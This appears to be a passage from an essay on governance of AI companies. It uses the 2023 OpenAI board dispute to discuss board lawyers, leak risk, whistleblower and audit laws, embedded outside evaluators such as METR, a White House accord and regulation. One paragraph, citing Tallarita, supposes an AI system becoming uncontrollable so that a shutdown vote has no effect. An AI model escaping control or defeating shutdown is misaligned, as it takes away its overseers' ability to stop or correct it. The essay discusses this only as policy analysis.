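Directors also have to understand what they are told. Board Agenda reports that Tallarita thinks AI companies need "cognitive distance" on their boards, meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people building the systems. He thought the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it because so many of its members were AI experts. But directors with more distance know less about the technology, so they depend even more on somebody independent to explain it.

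### Lawyers, reasons and a successor

A company's general counsel works for the company and usually reports to the chief executive, so a board that may dismiss the chief executive needs its own lawyers. Such lawyers could have helped OpenAI's directors answer Kwon when he accused them of breaching their duties.

A board may struggle to keep legal advice from a chief executive who is also a director, as Altman was. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), J. Travis Laster, the judge who later decided the Market Basket case, held that directors can normally see the legal advice given to their board. The board can withhold advice from a director if it openly forms a committee with separate lawyers, or once the conflict between the director and the board is plain. But forming a committee during a dispute warns the chief executive. A permanent committee of outside directors with a regular law firm and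 a small staff would avoid this, because its meetings would be routine.

The lawyers would first find out what the board can publish. At the University of Virginia, confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements delayed the board's explanation until it was too late. When a board hires a chief executive, it can deal with that problem by making sure the contract lets it state its reasons for a dismissal. The board should also ask each important witness whether they would repeat the complaint under their own name, which Murati had not agreed to do.

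Finding a successor requires a similar conversation. Murati accepted the interim job on Friday and by Monday had signed the letter against the board. The directors needed to ask her before the vote whether she would stay if most of the staff threatened to leave and the largest investor wanted Altman back, which is much harder to promise than to take the job. If she had said no, they would have known they had no successor. Any company needs an emergency plan in case its chief executive falls ill, so a board can discuss most of this with two or three candidates every year without revealing a plan to dismiss anyone.

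### Whom to tell before the vote

OpenAI's directors kept their plans secret before the vote, which prevented Altman from organizing against them but also meant they couldn't learn how the staff and Microsoft would react.

Invented figures can illustrate how a board might weigh the benefit of preparing people for a chief executive's dismissal against the risk of a leak. Suppose a dismissal that surprises everyone has a 30% chance of holding. If the directors prepare a few key people first, the chance rises to 70%, but if the chief executive finds out beforehand, it falls to 15%. Each person they tell has a 5% chance of revealing the plan.

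If the board tells five people, the plan stays secret 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and the dismissal has about a 58% chance of holding. If it tells thirty, the plan stays secret only 21% of the time, and the dismissal has about a 27% chance of holding, slightly worse than if the board told nobody. The board should therefore speak beforehand only to the few people whose refusal would ruin the plan, such as the successor and the heads of the main research teams, and tell everyone else at the announcement.

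Suppliers are the hardest case because they may prefer the chief executive. If one of the five people is the head of a cloud company who has a 50% chance of warning the chief executive, the dismissal has only about a 37% chance of holding. But leaving the supplier out is also dangerous. Microsoft got a few minutes' notice in 2023, and by that Sunday it was offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

A board could do better by negotiating with its computing supplier before any dispute arises. It might ask for a contract that guarantees computing capacity on unchanged terms for ninety days after any change of chief executive. Because the clause would also cover departures through illness or retirement, the supplier would have little reason to see it as a threat, though it might want something in return.

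Directors can also suspend a chief executive before deciding on dismissal. Market Basket's board suspended its chief executive with pay and fired him more than three months later. A suspension gives the lawyers time to test the evidence, and if the evidence is weak, the directors can reinstate the chief executive without having to resign. However, the suspended executive can use that time to organize.

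### Whistleblowers and audits

Even when a board has prepared well, staff, customers and investors have only the directors' word for what went wrong. Two state laws could give a board evidence that others collected.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An AI developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with authority to investigate.

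SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it. McCauley learned of the unreviewed release in India only by chance, but a safety researcher who knows of a similar case today has a formal way to reach the whole board.

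The channel has gaps, though. Much of what troubled OpenAI's directors, such as executives being set against one another, would fall well short of a catastrophic risk. A product engineer who notices a skipped review may not count as someone who manages such risks. Quarterly reporting is slow when a release is weeks away. And since the company runs the channel, a wary board might want the company's internal auditors to receive the reports. Schuett suggests this role for them because they are independent of management.

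Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028. A yearly audit would give a board an outsider's account of whether the company follows its own safety rules and how that changes from year to year. But it would be too slow to settle most disputes about a particular product. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would fall between audits.

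European rules deal more directly with the board's role. Gomez and colleagues explain that companies signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have someone assess how they identify and control the largest risks, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But the code lets each company choose who does this, so it could choose people whom the chief executive can dismiss.

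### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

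Anthropic started within about a month. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), dated October 15, announced access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR's researchers as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, OpenAI had still only promised its version in the week of the announcement.

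The terms on which outside evaluators work matter more than how much access they get. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with them. Other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

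OpenAI's directors lost because nobody outside the boardroom could check their reasons, and METR's reports could help a board with that problem. If METR had already published a finding that a model skipped its safety review, employees would not have to take the directors' word for it. But METR assesses risks, incidents and safety practices, so its reports would be less useful for establishing whether a chief executive misled his directors in conversation. Legally privileged material, which would normally include an investigation by the board's lawyers, is also off limits.

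Evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic thinks they should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially, which would remove the financial interest that most employees have. But the company still chooses its evaluators, so those who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

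Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which some regulators place their own staff inside large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, since a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and leave some areas unexamined. Managers could mislead a board by presenting METR's silence on a subject as approval.

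### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to control and monitor its models and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator is also to check the controls, and an independent board committee is to receive reports from both and make sure that the company fixes any problems they find.

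In principle, this would provide much of what OpenAI's old board lacked, because the committee would hear from two groups whose job is to find fault with the company's controls. A chief executive would also find it awkward to withhold a report the company had publicly promised.

However, the committee cannot enforce the accord in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore pick an auditor whose methods suit it.

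| Support | What a board could get from it | Who chooses and pays the outsider | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rules (SB 53) | Staff reports at least every quarter | No outsider; the company runs the channel | In force |
| Annual audits (SB 315) | A yearly check on safety practices | Presumably the developer, as with financial audits | Begin in 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Published findings that management cannot veto | Anthropic chose METR, which employs the evaluators | Under way since October |
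| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Similar findings, if OpenAI accepts similar terms | Presumably OpenAI would choose | Promised |
| White House accord | Reports from an internal team and an outside auditor | Each company chooses, presumably at its own expense | Signed, but voluntary |

None of these measures lets a board force employees to stay or prevent another company from hiring them. But they can make a good decision easier to defend, which should matter most to employees who have not yet taken sides.

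### Whether company governance can be enough

Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that AI companies need outside regulation. Tallarita (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion through a more theoretical argument in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*.

According to Jotwell, Tallarita argues that contracts cannot cover every situation, so company law gives someone the right to decide whatever they leave open. If a factory turns out to be dangerous, for example, its owner can close it. That right is useful only while an order to stop still has an effect. If an AI system became uncontrollable, a board's vote to shut it down would do nothing. Tallarita therefore wants "extraordinary legal controls" of the kind that governments use against nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. He thinks good company governance can help until those controls exist.

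A government could not switch off an uncontrollable system either, so this argument is only a reason for somebody to act early, which a board could do as well as a state. The better reason to involve the state is that its rules can bind every company at once.

That would strengthen a board's position in a revolt. In the earlier calculation for OpenAI's board, giving in scored 30 and losing the staff to a company with no mission board scored 10. If the law forbade any company to release the dangerous model without the same safety tests, losing the staff might score 40, because their new employer could not simply release what the old board had stopped. The directors would then do better to hold out even if they were certain everyone would leave.

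The slow pace of lawmaking is a reason to start on the laws sooner, even if it is also an objection to relying on them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to the slow-speaking Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that "passing laws can take time", so companies should set voluntary standards in parallel. In Illinois, companies could release several more generations of models before the state's audits begin. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now proposes legislation that would cover audits and embedded evaluators.

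The other reply is that an industry can capture its regulators as well as its boards. In May 2026 a draft federal order would have given the government 90 days of access to advanced models before their release. Trump asked for about a month in the order he signed in June, which Defense One reported under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Craig McDonogh, an adviser cited by PPC Land, says that Trump put off signing the stricter version after industry objected. This shows that companies can weaken a rule before it takes effect, although some people may have sincerely favored a shorter review.

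Even a government that gives way to industry can leave a board better off than no government involvement would. Thirty days of outside review is more than OpenAI's directors had in 2023, and the attorneys general later protected the nonprofit's control against the company's plan. A worse outcome would be a weak rule that managers could cite as proof of safety whenever a board asked for more.

Public rules would be useful for the choice of evaluators, where self-regulation is plainly weakest. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed requiring developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies cannot pick a lenient one. Until such a system exists, a board can remove part of the conflict of interest by choosing the evaluator itself, rather than letting managers choose who will judge their work.
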